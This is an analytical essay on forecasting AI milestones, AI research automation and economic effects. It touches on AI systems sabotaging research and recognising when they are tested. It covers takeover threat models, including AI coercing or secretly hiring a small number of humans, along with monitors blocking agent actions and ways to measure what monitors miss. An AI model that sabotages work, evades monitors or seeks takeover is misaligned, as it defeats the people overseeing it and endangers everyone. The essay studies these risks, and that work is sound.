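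To count as self-sufficient, AI systems that lacked some necessary knowledge would have to learn it before their existing machines wore out. They might have time for trial and error in an empty factory if they had five years' worth of working chips and spare parts, but perhaps not if they depended on weekly deliveries.

### Routes without robots

AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. These machines could form a new industrial base without copying the existing one. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

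Lee doesn't rule this out, and thinks human biology may have advantages that steel and plastic can't match, such as the ability to heal. But he argues that a new kind of technology might take decades to develop. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on this route, and says she and Lee disagree about how fast systems far smarter than the best humans could invent radically new things.

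Data on robot factories can't settle that. This also makes self-sufficient AI a less useful milestone to watch, because nearly all the visible signs belong to the robot route. On the laboratory route, a forecaster could see very few robots each year until the new technology worked.

### What Cotra and Lee would watch

For the robot route, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make and how good they are. Cotra wants to see a graph of improvements in robotic hands and to know whether a company with $100 million could build a great hand today. If robots' ability to handle varied tasks stagnated over the next couple of years, she would forecast a later date for this route. Lee would look especially at cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would make him think he was wrong, even if they weren't very good.

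Cotra and Lee interpret specialised robots differently. If TSMC and the power companies handed more tasks to machines of any kind, Cotra would take it as a sign that her forecast was on track. Lee expects that to happen anyway. He thinks companies will automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, and hire a person for the rest. If robotics improved quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would conclude that humans still had a role that AI would struggle to fill.

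### How many humans would AI still need?

Cotra told Lee that self-sufficient AI would be "a pretty late milestone" and that weaker versions would probably be more useful for policy. She mainly suggests tracking how many working humans a given population of AI systems needs. The population is self-sufficient when that number reaches zero. She guesses the number is in the tens of millions today, and wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and measure how the number falls over time.

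The number matters because AI systems that wanted to take over would have to keep these people working. The world has about eight billion people, so an AI that needed 20 million helpers would need one person in every 400, and governments would notice a movement that large. An AI that needed 2,000 would need only one in four million. It could hire some of them without telling them what the work was for, threaten others, and accept help from people who wanted AI to win. Cotra says that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important in takeover scenarios.

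The skills of those people also matter. A thousand engineers who can run a chip factory would be hard to find or replace. But nearly anyone could fill the jobs of the thousand unskilled workers Cotra also imagines, who wear head cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them while millions of robots do most of the physical work.

Lee agrees that AI could direct a society of willing human workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would need far more than thousands of people. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables and fix whatever breaks at a mine in Chile, and these jobs are spread around the world. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at each site, a person still has to be there to do the rest.

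If he is right, the number of humans needed could fail to fall steadily as automation rises. Suppose an AI population depends on two million sites with ten workers each, and robots take over 90% of the work. The number of workers needed falls from 20 million to 2 million. If the robots' share then rose to 99%, the number would stay at 2 million, because every site would still need somebody on hand. It might then collapse within a few years if humanoids became able to do the last 1%. A researcher who tracked only the robots' share of the work would see slow progress toward full automation, and could miss how suddenly the need for people might end.

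Anyone measuring how many people it takes to keep AIs running would first have to choose a time period, the size of the AI population, and whether to count the farmers and doctors who keep the workers alive. The period matters because AI companies could keep existing chips running for a year with many fewer people than they would need to replace all the chips. An AI that needed 2,000 technicians might need thousands more people to support them, unless robots could provide that support.

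A high number doesn't prove safety, because AI systems that already controlled governments or companies could keep 20 million people at work by paying ordinary wages, and most of those people might never know who was in charge. The number is most useful for judging the danger from an AI that has to act in secret or against open resistance.

### Comparing the milestones

The number of humans needed is the best of these milestones for tracking takeover risk from year to year, if somebody does the survey. It is clearer than takeover capability and can give warning before it reaches zero. But it covers only the physical side of the risk, and AI might become dangerous through research while the number is still in the millions.

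For that reason, forecasters also need to watch the automation of AI research and development, or *AI R&D automation*. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades progress towards it by how much AI speeds up research work. A "3x AI", for instance, helps a company as much as making all its research staff work three times as fast. This measure leaves out many other factors that affect the overall pace of AI progress, such as limits on computing power. The measure is only indirectly linked to takeover, because faster research would still have to lead to systems that are both able and inclined to take control.

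Takeover-capable AI is still the most important milestone for a forecaster concerned about takeover, and the other milestones can help estimate its date. Self-sufficient AI is most useful as an upper bound on forecasts of extinction.

| Milestone | Clarity | Closeness to takeover | Lead time | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover-capable AI | Low. The date depends on who else has powerful AI, or on which interventions are plausible | Very close | Perhaps none, as an attempt could follow at once | Low. Nobody can safely run the test |
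| Self-sufficient AI | Fairly high, except while a few humans remain and nobody knows whether AI could replace them | Necessary for extinction by AI that wants to survive, but not for takeover | Perhaps none, as takeover could come years earlier | Fair on the robot route, low on others |
| Number of humans needed | Fair, once researchers fix the period, the AI population and who counts | Fairly close, especially for secret or coercive takeovers | Possibly years, unless the number collapses suddenly | Potentially high, but only with a survey of the whole supply chain |
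| AI R&D automation | Fair, though any threshold is somewhat arbitrary | Indirect | Possibly a year or more, but less if progress then speeds up sharply | Fair inside AI companies, low outside |

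## Which milestones show whether AI is speeding up its own development?

Forecasters watch the automation of AI research mainly because it could bring every later milestone closer. Suppose takeover-capable AI is 12 years away at today's pace. If AI systems take over AI research in three years and then triple the pace, the remaining nine years' worth of progress will take three years, and takeover-capable AI will arrive in six. If they instead multiply the pace by ten, it will arrive in just under four years.

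The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Specialists still disagree about whether automating AI development would have that effect. At a July 2025 CSET workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), some participants with strong views expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, while the others expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

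The participants often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. Some pictured a feedback loop in which AI would speed up research by perhaps 20% at first, then make it 10, 100 and 1,000 times faster as the AI improved. That loop could fizzle out if the gains from each round were too small to drive the next. On another view, AI would never manage certain tasks, such as devising new research programmes, and the speed of the humans doing them would limit overall progress. Or progress might keep creating new kinds of work that only humans could do, so that it could be very fast and still depend on them.

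AI would do a growing share of today's research tasks in all of these cases, at least at first, so a forecaster who tracks only that share can't tell the cases apart. The forecaster also needs to know how much AI speeds up the work.

### Measuring AI's help in labour

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research and development in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as tripling the speed of staff who have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. Greenblatt assumes that the company has about six months to fit the new AI into its work and can spend as much on computing for AI assistance as it does on salaries. He excludes hardware research.

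In late 2024 he guessed what AI would be like at each level:

| Level | Abilities | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | As smart as a weak junior engineer at Google, but much faster and more knowledgeable, with occasional very stupid mistakes | About 1.6 times |
| 10x AI | As smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, though somewhat less reliable | About 3.2 times |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI) | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at least twice as fast, and at most five times as expensive | Very unclear, perhaps 15 times |

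He later wished he had added AI that can fully automate AI research, which he would probably place below TEDAI. For example, an AI might be able to do all AI research while still being worse than people at interpreting images.

Greenblatt measures labour because the overall pace of progress depends on more than how good the AI is. If two companies used the same AI, the one with far fewer chips would wait longer for experiments, so its progress would speed up less. He mostly uses the levels to discuss the danger from the AI systems themselves, so he wants a measure that would be about the same in both companies.

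### From faster labour to faster progress

Anyone who wants to know how soon later milestones will arrive still needs the overall pace. Greenblatt's rough conversion assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing power. AI speeds up only the software part. He also subtracts a "tax", because faster researchers are held back more by a shortage of computing power. For a 3x AI, the formula is:

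overall pace = 2/5 × (1 + 2 × (1 − tax)) + 3/5

The 1 stands for the work the staff would have done anyway, and the 2 for the extra labour. Greenblatt guesses that the tax is about 25%, which reduces the extra labour from 2 to 1.5, so software improves 2.5 times as fast. Two fifths of 2.5 is 1, and adding the three fifths from computing power gives 1.6. The result would be 1.8 with no tax and 1.4 with a 50% tax.

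For other levels, the 2 becomes the labour multiplier minus one. Greenblatt expects the tax to rise as labour speeds up. His figure of 3.2 for a 10x AI implies a tax of about 39%.

He also suggests a simpler starting guess, that software progress speeds up by the square root of the labour multiplier. Under this rule, overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast with a 3x AI and 1.9 times as fast with a 10x AI. Two people who agree that a company has a 10x AI could therefore disagree about whether the pace of its progress has tripled or not quite doubled.

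### When AI makes the training data

One commenter objected that the definition doesn't work for modern training methods. Companies train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, partly on data that earlier AI systems generated or graded. Without such data, a company might be unable to build equally good models even if its employees thought twice as fast. On Greenblatt's definition, the rather ordinary AI that helped train the first reasoning models might then already have been more than a 2x AI, which is clearly not what he meant.

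Greenblatt replied that he counts only speedups to work that employees do or typically would do, and admitted that this makes the definition less precise. As a narrower alternative, he suggested measuring how much more productive AI makes research engineers. Researchers could in principle test this by comparing engineers with and without the AI.

The commenter replied that the new version could fail in the opposite way, because an AI might be mediocre at the staff's usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off very rapid progress. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term. But one employee of an AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. It is hard to say how many of them count as work he would otherwise have done.

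A reply to the commenter suggested also counting an AI as 2x if overall progress is more than 1.5 times as fast for any reason. That would cover the mass-produced environments but bring back the dependence on computing power that Greenblatt wanted to avoid.

### What happens without the humans

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones for any sector of the economy by imagining that all the humans, or all the AI systems, stop working. This avoids the question of which work counts. *Adequacy* is the first time the sector could produce anything at all without humans. *Parity* is the first time that losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the humans would. *Supremacy* is the first time output would rise if the humans left.

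These invented figures show how a sector might pass through them:

| Stage | Output with both | Output without humans | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 29 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 101 | 5 |

The two losses don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra thinks farm output would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. It would fall by 100% without farmers, so the machines aren't adequate despite their large contribution. AI has reached supremacy in chess, because a human partner can't improve a good program's play and only slows it down. Cotra considers AI research fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25% without the technical staff, a threshold somewhere between parity and supremacy.

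Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, their suppliers and power plants. She expects research adequacy within a couple of years and research parity perhaps a couple of years later. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of the thousands they have now, and she thinks this would lead to research supremacy within another year.

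The resulting AI systems would probably need much less data to learn new skills, including mining and operating robots. She therefore expects the production milestones to depend mainly on how fast companies can build and install the machines. Production adequacy is roughly when AI becomes self-sufficient, and production supremacy is well past that point.

AI could reach research adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra's best guess is that if all humans stopped doing AI research now, teams of AI agents would get catastrophically stuck and progress would end within weeks. But she wouldn't be "totally shocked" to learn that AI had already reached the milestone, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still make a little progress over several years. To find out, a company would have to keep its researchers away from their work for years, and if the agents were only barely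 adequate, it would lose nearly all its output.

Parity is also hard to observe, because no company wants to do without either its staff or its AI. An AI outage gives some evidence, but staff can often put off the affected work for a day, so a short outage is less disruptive than a permanent loss would be.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Kokotajlo's group forecasts the automated coder, a milestone close to Cotra's parity but limited to one part of AI research, software engineering. A company could therefore reach it while still relying completely on people to decide which experiments to run. Unlike Cotra, the group defines its milestone by whether the company would rather give up its human software engineers or its AI, so costs matter as well as output. If engineers' salaries rose and computing power became cheaper, the milestone might arrive a little sooner with the same AI.

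In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reports that his median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder had moved to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The group also forecasts TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both men's medians for this milestone moved about a year and a half earlier in the same update. The definition is looser than that of Greenblatt's similarly named milestone, which requires the AI to be better than the experts and limits its cost. An AI that only matched the experts, at 100 times the price, would meet the group's definition but not Greenblatt's.

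Kokotajlo's forecast changed partly because he revised what he thought an automated coder would need. He had assumed it would need to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person three years, but he cut the task length to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, as he estimated, that revision alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group had also shortened its estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

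Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner than they did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had expected AI that builds itself by the end of 2028 but now thinks 2027 is more likely, according to Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (2026).

### What researchers could measure

Tests of AI systems can give early warning, because a system usually has an ability before a company relies on it. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder, from software and hardware engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to setting a research strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. There may be little evidence about those rungs until shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the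 next.

Progress on the easier milestones has been fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. But Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

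*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, many of which need that sort of evidence. One would compare how well people, AI systems and mixed teams do the same research tasks. This is the nearest thing to a small-scale test of Cotra's milestones. If AI systems alone did better than mixed teams, AI would have reached something like supremacy on those tasks. The results would depend on how skilled the people were, and real research is much messier than a set of test problems.

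Other metrics use a company's ordinary records. If AI is replacing researchers, the company might employ fewer of them, or computing power might take a larger share of the research budget. Either could also happen for other reasons. For example, the company might be buying more chips. Chan and colleagues also suggest listing what AI systems are allowed to do without human approval, and using software to track how researchers spend their time. A move from writing code to checking it would be a sign of automation, but the tracking raises privacy problems. Chan and colleagues think the metrics work best in combination.

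It would help if every company divided up the work in the same way. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the American government's database of occupations. With such a list, forecasters could compare one company's figure for "writing experiment code" with another's.

Better data might not settle the argument about an intelligence explosion. If AI struggles with a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress will take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress will blame the software that connects the AI to the computer. Toner and colleagues found that both sides could explain away contrary evidence in this way, but they still consider the data well worth collecting.

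### The companies' own figures

Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work (AL3 or above), and none of the work was at AL5.

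To produce the August figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If Claude overrates work by Claude, the figure is too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledged this risk and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would matter less for the trend, because it would affect every month's rating.

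The 26% is also a share of the work, not a speed. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else stayed the same, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if staff spend the time they save checking its work.

Code has the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from several economic models that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

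Suppose, for simplicity, that code and all other research work contribute equally, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Under one standard formula, eight times as much code with no other change would multiply research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. But Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI used three lines where a person would have used one, the extra code would multiply output by only about 1.6.

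Asking people directly isn't much more reliable. In a survey on AI use, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they know its earlier research, which found that people's sense of how much AI helps them can differ from the measured effect.

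METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR's review found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticized the survey's small sample and the phrasing of its questions, and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. A company that watches only for full automation could miss most of the acceleration.

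In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because people still direct the work, the intern falls well short of OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

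### Passing one milestone and failing another

Whether Anthropic had automated its research in September 2026 depended on which milestone a forecaster had chosen. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month, according to a stock market filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But Anthropic said the same month that it had not reached its threshold for a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress.

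| Possible milestone | Anthropic's figure | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes most of the new code | Over 90% in September | Yes |
| Claude at least collaborates on most AI research | Over 90% in August | Yes |
| Claude leads most AI research | 26% in August | Not by August |
| Claude does some area of AI research with no human involved | None in August | Not by August |
| The pace of AI progress doubles and stays doubled | Threshold unmet in September | No, by Anthropic's own account |

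These results are compatible because writing code is only one step in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic found its staff couldn't review code fast enough once Claude wrote more of it.

Another possible milestone in the filing came in April 2026, when the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude first exceeded its staff costs for the month. This resembles Chan and colleagues' metric for the share of research spending that goes on computing power, but it is a much weaker sign of automation. Anthropic valued its use of Claude at the prices it charges customers, excluded stock compensation from staff costs, and counted the whole company, including sales.

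### Has progress doubled?

The doubling threshold matters most for when later milestones arrive, and newer evidence puts Anthropic close to it. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, so the data fit a doubling but also a considerably smaller increase. Whether about a year of faster progress counts as "sustained" also depends on how the term is defined.

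The cause of the increase also matters, because a new training method can speed up progress without AI having done any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the change at Anthropic, and concluded that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of it.

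Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it was commercially sensitive and might have helped rivals speed up. METR also relied on Anthropic for data, and Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests.

The results give a rough test of Greenblatt's conversion. If AI caused the whole increase, a pace of 1.9 would require a 4x AI at his 25% tax, or a 10.6x AI under the square-root rule. Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. At the 39% tax implied for a 10x AI, a 12x AI should multiply the pace by about 3.7. The square-root rule gives 2.0, much closer to METR's estimate.

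One explanation is that a shortage of computing power slows researchers more than Greenblatt's tax allows for. Another is that staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as people often do. A third is that the newest models hadn't had time to affect the results, since Anthropic finished training the latest one in September or October. If so, progress will speed up further in the coming months. The comparison is loose in any case, because Greenblatt measures from the AI of January 2023, while METR compares two periods in which Anthropic was already using AI.

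The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, which makes such acceleration harder to track from outside. Toner and colleagues list the gap between a company's internal and public models as an indicator of automation, because a company that gains an advantage from its best model may keep it private for longer. They warn that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the new systems began to act outside the company.

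### Motives, the physical world and human responses

An AI's level of labour acceleration doesn't depend on its goals. A 10x AI that followed its developers' intentions could speed up research by the same amount as one that was waiting for a chance to sabotage them, but only the second would be likely to attempt a takeover. Several of Chan and colleagues' metrics track this difference, such as the number of incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. Tests for bad behaviour may understate the problem, because AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

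Anthropic's monitoring figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In August 2026 its research and engineering agents made more than one billion decisions, and its monitor blocked about one in every 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Some of the blocked decisions may have been innocent mistakes, and the count excludes any sabotage the monitor missed. Chan and colleagues suggest estimating how much the monitor misses by telling an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting and recording how often the monitor catches it.

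Automated research also wouldn't give AI systems factories or power stations. At the CSET workshop, some participants thought it self-evident that an AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others expected companies to have to collect data for each new field at great expense. The disagreement depends partly on how much data the AI would need to learn a new skill, and partly on whether it could avoid slow trial and error by practising in simulations. If it needed a lot of data and a lot of trial and error, large effects outside the AI companies would lag behind automated research, and governments would have time to respond. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring whether AI systems learn from less data as AI research becomes more automated.

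People may also respond before research is fully automated. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged them to do. A forecaster who extrapolates the rise from 1% to 26% assumes that the companies won't agree to this.

Chan and colleagues recommend tracking the gap between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more code than people can read, or narrow it by giving people better tools for checking. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Safety may benefit less, because progress on it is harder to measure. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety, though the company considers this a conservative estimate and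 says some safety work needs people more than computers. If AI tripled the pace of capabilities research but only doubled the pace of safety research, takeover would be more likely than if it tripled both, even though dangerous systems would arrive at the same time.

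## Which milestones show how large the effects would be?

To judge how large the effects of AI would be, forecasters need milestones defined by consequences, such as faster economic growth, lost jobs or deaths. An AI company doubling the pace of its research isn't such a milestone, because it could happen without changing anyone's wages or causing any deaths. Milestones defined by consequences usually come late, because someone has to build the system, many other people have to use it, and the effects then have to grow large enough to reach the milestone.

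Forecasters can estimate effects earlier by asking conditional questions, such as how fast the world economy would grow if AI could do all remote office work. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions to make forecasts more useful to officials, since a probability alone doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome. A labour ministry could ask for two forecasts of unemployment, one with a retraining programme and one without.

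### Growth, work and unemployment

The broadest economic milestones concern world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes several in order to argue against them. The table converts their growth rates into doubling times.

| Annual growth | Time for output to double | Significance |
|---|---|---|
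| 3% | 23 years | Roughly the recent rate |
| 9% | 8 years | What Kokotajlo would call a noticeable acceleration |
| 19% | 4 years | Part of Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff |
| 30% | 2.6 years | A tenfold acceleration |
| 100% | 1 year | The other part of Christiano's test |

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI advances from modest abilities to far beyond human ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. People could confirm such a doubling only when it was nearly complete. Ajeya Cotra's milestone is software that would make growth ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This avoids the wait because the growth doesn't have to happen first, but forecasters have to estimate the effect instead of reading it from statistics.

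Another economic milestone is the share of work that AI can do. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) is mainly about how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AGI, which could perform all of them. His best guess is that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much computing power as training the 20% AI, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. Because the weights are fixed at 2022 values, tasks don't drop out of the total once AI can do them, as jobs do in the Fiverr milestone.

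Automating the same share of work can have very different effects, depending on what the displaced workers do next. Suppose AI takes over 20% of all work at almost no cost. If the displaced workers spread evenly over the remaining 80%, the economy can produce a quarter more of everything. Over ten years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot by historical standards but far short of a tenfold acceleration. If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, output stays about the same and a fifth of the workforce is idle.

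Official unemployment rates can understate lost work because they usually count only people who are looking for a job. Someone who gives up looking, retires early or goes back to university leaves the count, so the rate can fall while AI is still destroying jobs. The share of people with jobs is a better measure, but the forecast should specify an age group, since an ageing population also lowers that share. Researchers surveyed in 2023 forecast full automation of labour for 2116, which is much too distant to help a ministry plan.

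### Takeover before growth

Kokotajlo objects to all the growth milestones because he thinks AI could bring about a point of no return years before world output speeds up. He considers this order likely, though he allows that growth could come first.

Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return as separate effects of AI. Growth speeds up some time after AI acquires the abilities that raise output, and the point of no return comes some time after AI acquires abilities that let it, or the people using it, shut others out of decisions about the future. The abilities may differ, and so may the delays. Anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. He also thinks that forecasting AI by extrapolating growth is a mistake, like predicting fossil fuel use from a graph of global temperatures.

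He gives several reasons why control could change hands first. New AI abilities are usually very expensive at first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace office workers, but it might be worth the money as a political faction's secret strategist. Raising world output also takes time, because it requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Conquest can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In a cold war, governments might keep their best AI off the market. And an unaligned AI might only have to persuade powerful people to keep ignoring a small group of critics.

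Regulation could have a similar effect. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the view that governments will stop AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine unless the AI is powerful enough to upset politics. The world might then have very strong AI tools without many people becoming richer.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for other peoples to change much about who would dominate the world. Yet world output still seemed to be following its ancient trend, and its growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. A commenter on the post replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700. By the commenter's figures, population grew about 0.4% a year between 1700 and 1820, more than twice the earlier rate.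 Kokotajlo conceded that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would probably accelerate there first.

The example is also weak because Europeans conquered with ships and guns, while the later growth came largely from steam engines and factories. AI would drive both the growth and the loss of control, which makes a gap of 150 years less likely. Kokotajlo recognises that the analogy is far from perfect and suggests that computers and the internet might correspond to the ships, and AI to the steam engine.

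Christiano wasn't persuaded, according to Kokotajlo's later review of his own post. Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier products. They could then deploy each version widely and grow the economy with it in the months or years before a much better version appeared. This depends largely on whether customers can adopt new versions quickly enough. A hospital may need a year to change how it keeps records, for example, while a company can release a new model every few months.

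Economic output could also give the wrong impression of the speed of takeoff. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI as capable as a human costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy much, so output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although people had little time to react. In another scenario, profitable AI products and minor disasters worry everyone for years, but AI is deployed too slowly to show up in the growth figures. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%, so the takeoff is fast by the same test.

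Kokotajlo prefers to judge the speed of takeoff by what people experience beforehand, such as whether small failures give them a chance to learn and whether many groups have advanced AI or only a few. He admits that this definition lacks precise resolution criteria, but he would rather sharpen a relevant definition than use a precise but irrelevant one.

His argument is a good reason not to wait for faster growth as a warning of takeover, but it hardly affects the use of output to measure severity. For a finance ministry that wants to know how much AI will add to tax revenue, growth is a close proxy. A point of no return that leaves growth unchanged doesn't help answer that question.

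### Why output is hard to fake

Output belongs among the milestones mainly because it measures what people actually produce and buy. A company can announce AGI or top a benchmark without making anyone more productive or raising a country's output. Measures of activity are easier to inflate than output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The effect measured by coding activity was therefore up to six times as large as the effect measured by releases, and download counts might have shown no effect.

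Output is an incomplete record even though it resists hype, and measured growth depends on which prices statisticians use. Suppose people spend 5% of their money on legal advice, and AI cuts its price by 99%. They then use 20 times as much legal advice and the same amount of everything else. The economy has grown by 95% if measured at the old prices, but by only 1% at the new ones. American statisticians use a kind of average of the two, which here gives about 40%. All three figures describe the same change in people's lives, so whether a milestone such as "output grows by 30% in a year" is reached could depend on the method. Output statistics also leave out most of the value of things people get free.

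Growth may even slow at first. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring. A valuable new technology may therefore initially reduce output and employment. If so, weak growth is poor evidence that AI can't do much.

### Firms and young workers in 2026

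A forecast of how many firms will use AI doesn't show how large the effects would be, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts the same as a bank that has automated its call centre. For example, the share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). If the share kept rising at this pace, half of firms would use AI by about 2031.

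More large firms are scaling up AI agents, but there is little sign so far of wider financial benefits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The agents may not be much use, or the firms may still be paying the restructuring costs that Aghion and Howitt describe. Competition could also have forced firms to pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, which imply very different futures.

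The employment figures show a sharper effect on a narrower group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is compatible with no widespread displacement. If, for example, these young people would otherwise make up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would be less than 0.4% of all jobs, which an ordinary rise or fall in hiring could hide.

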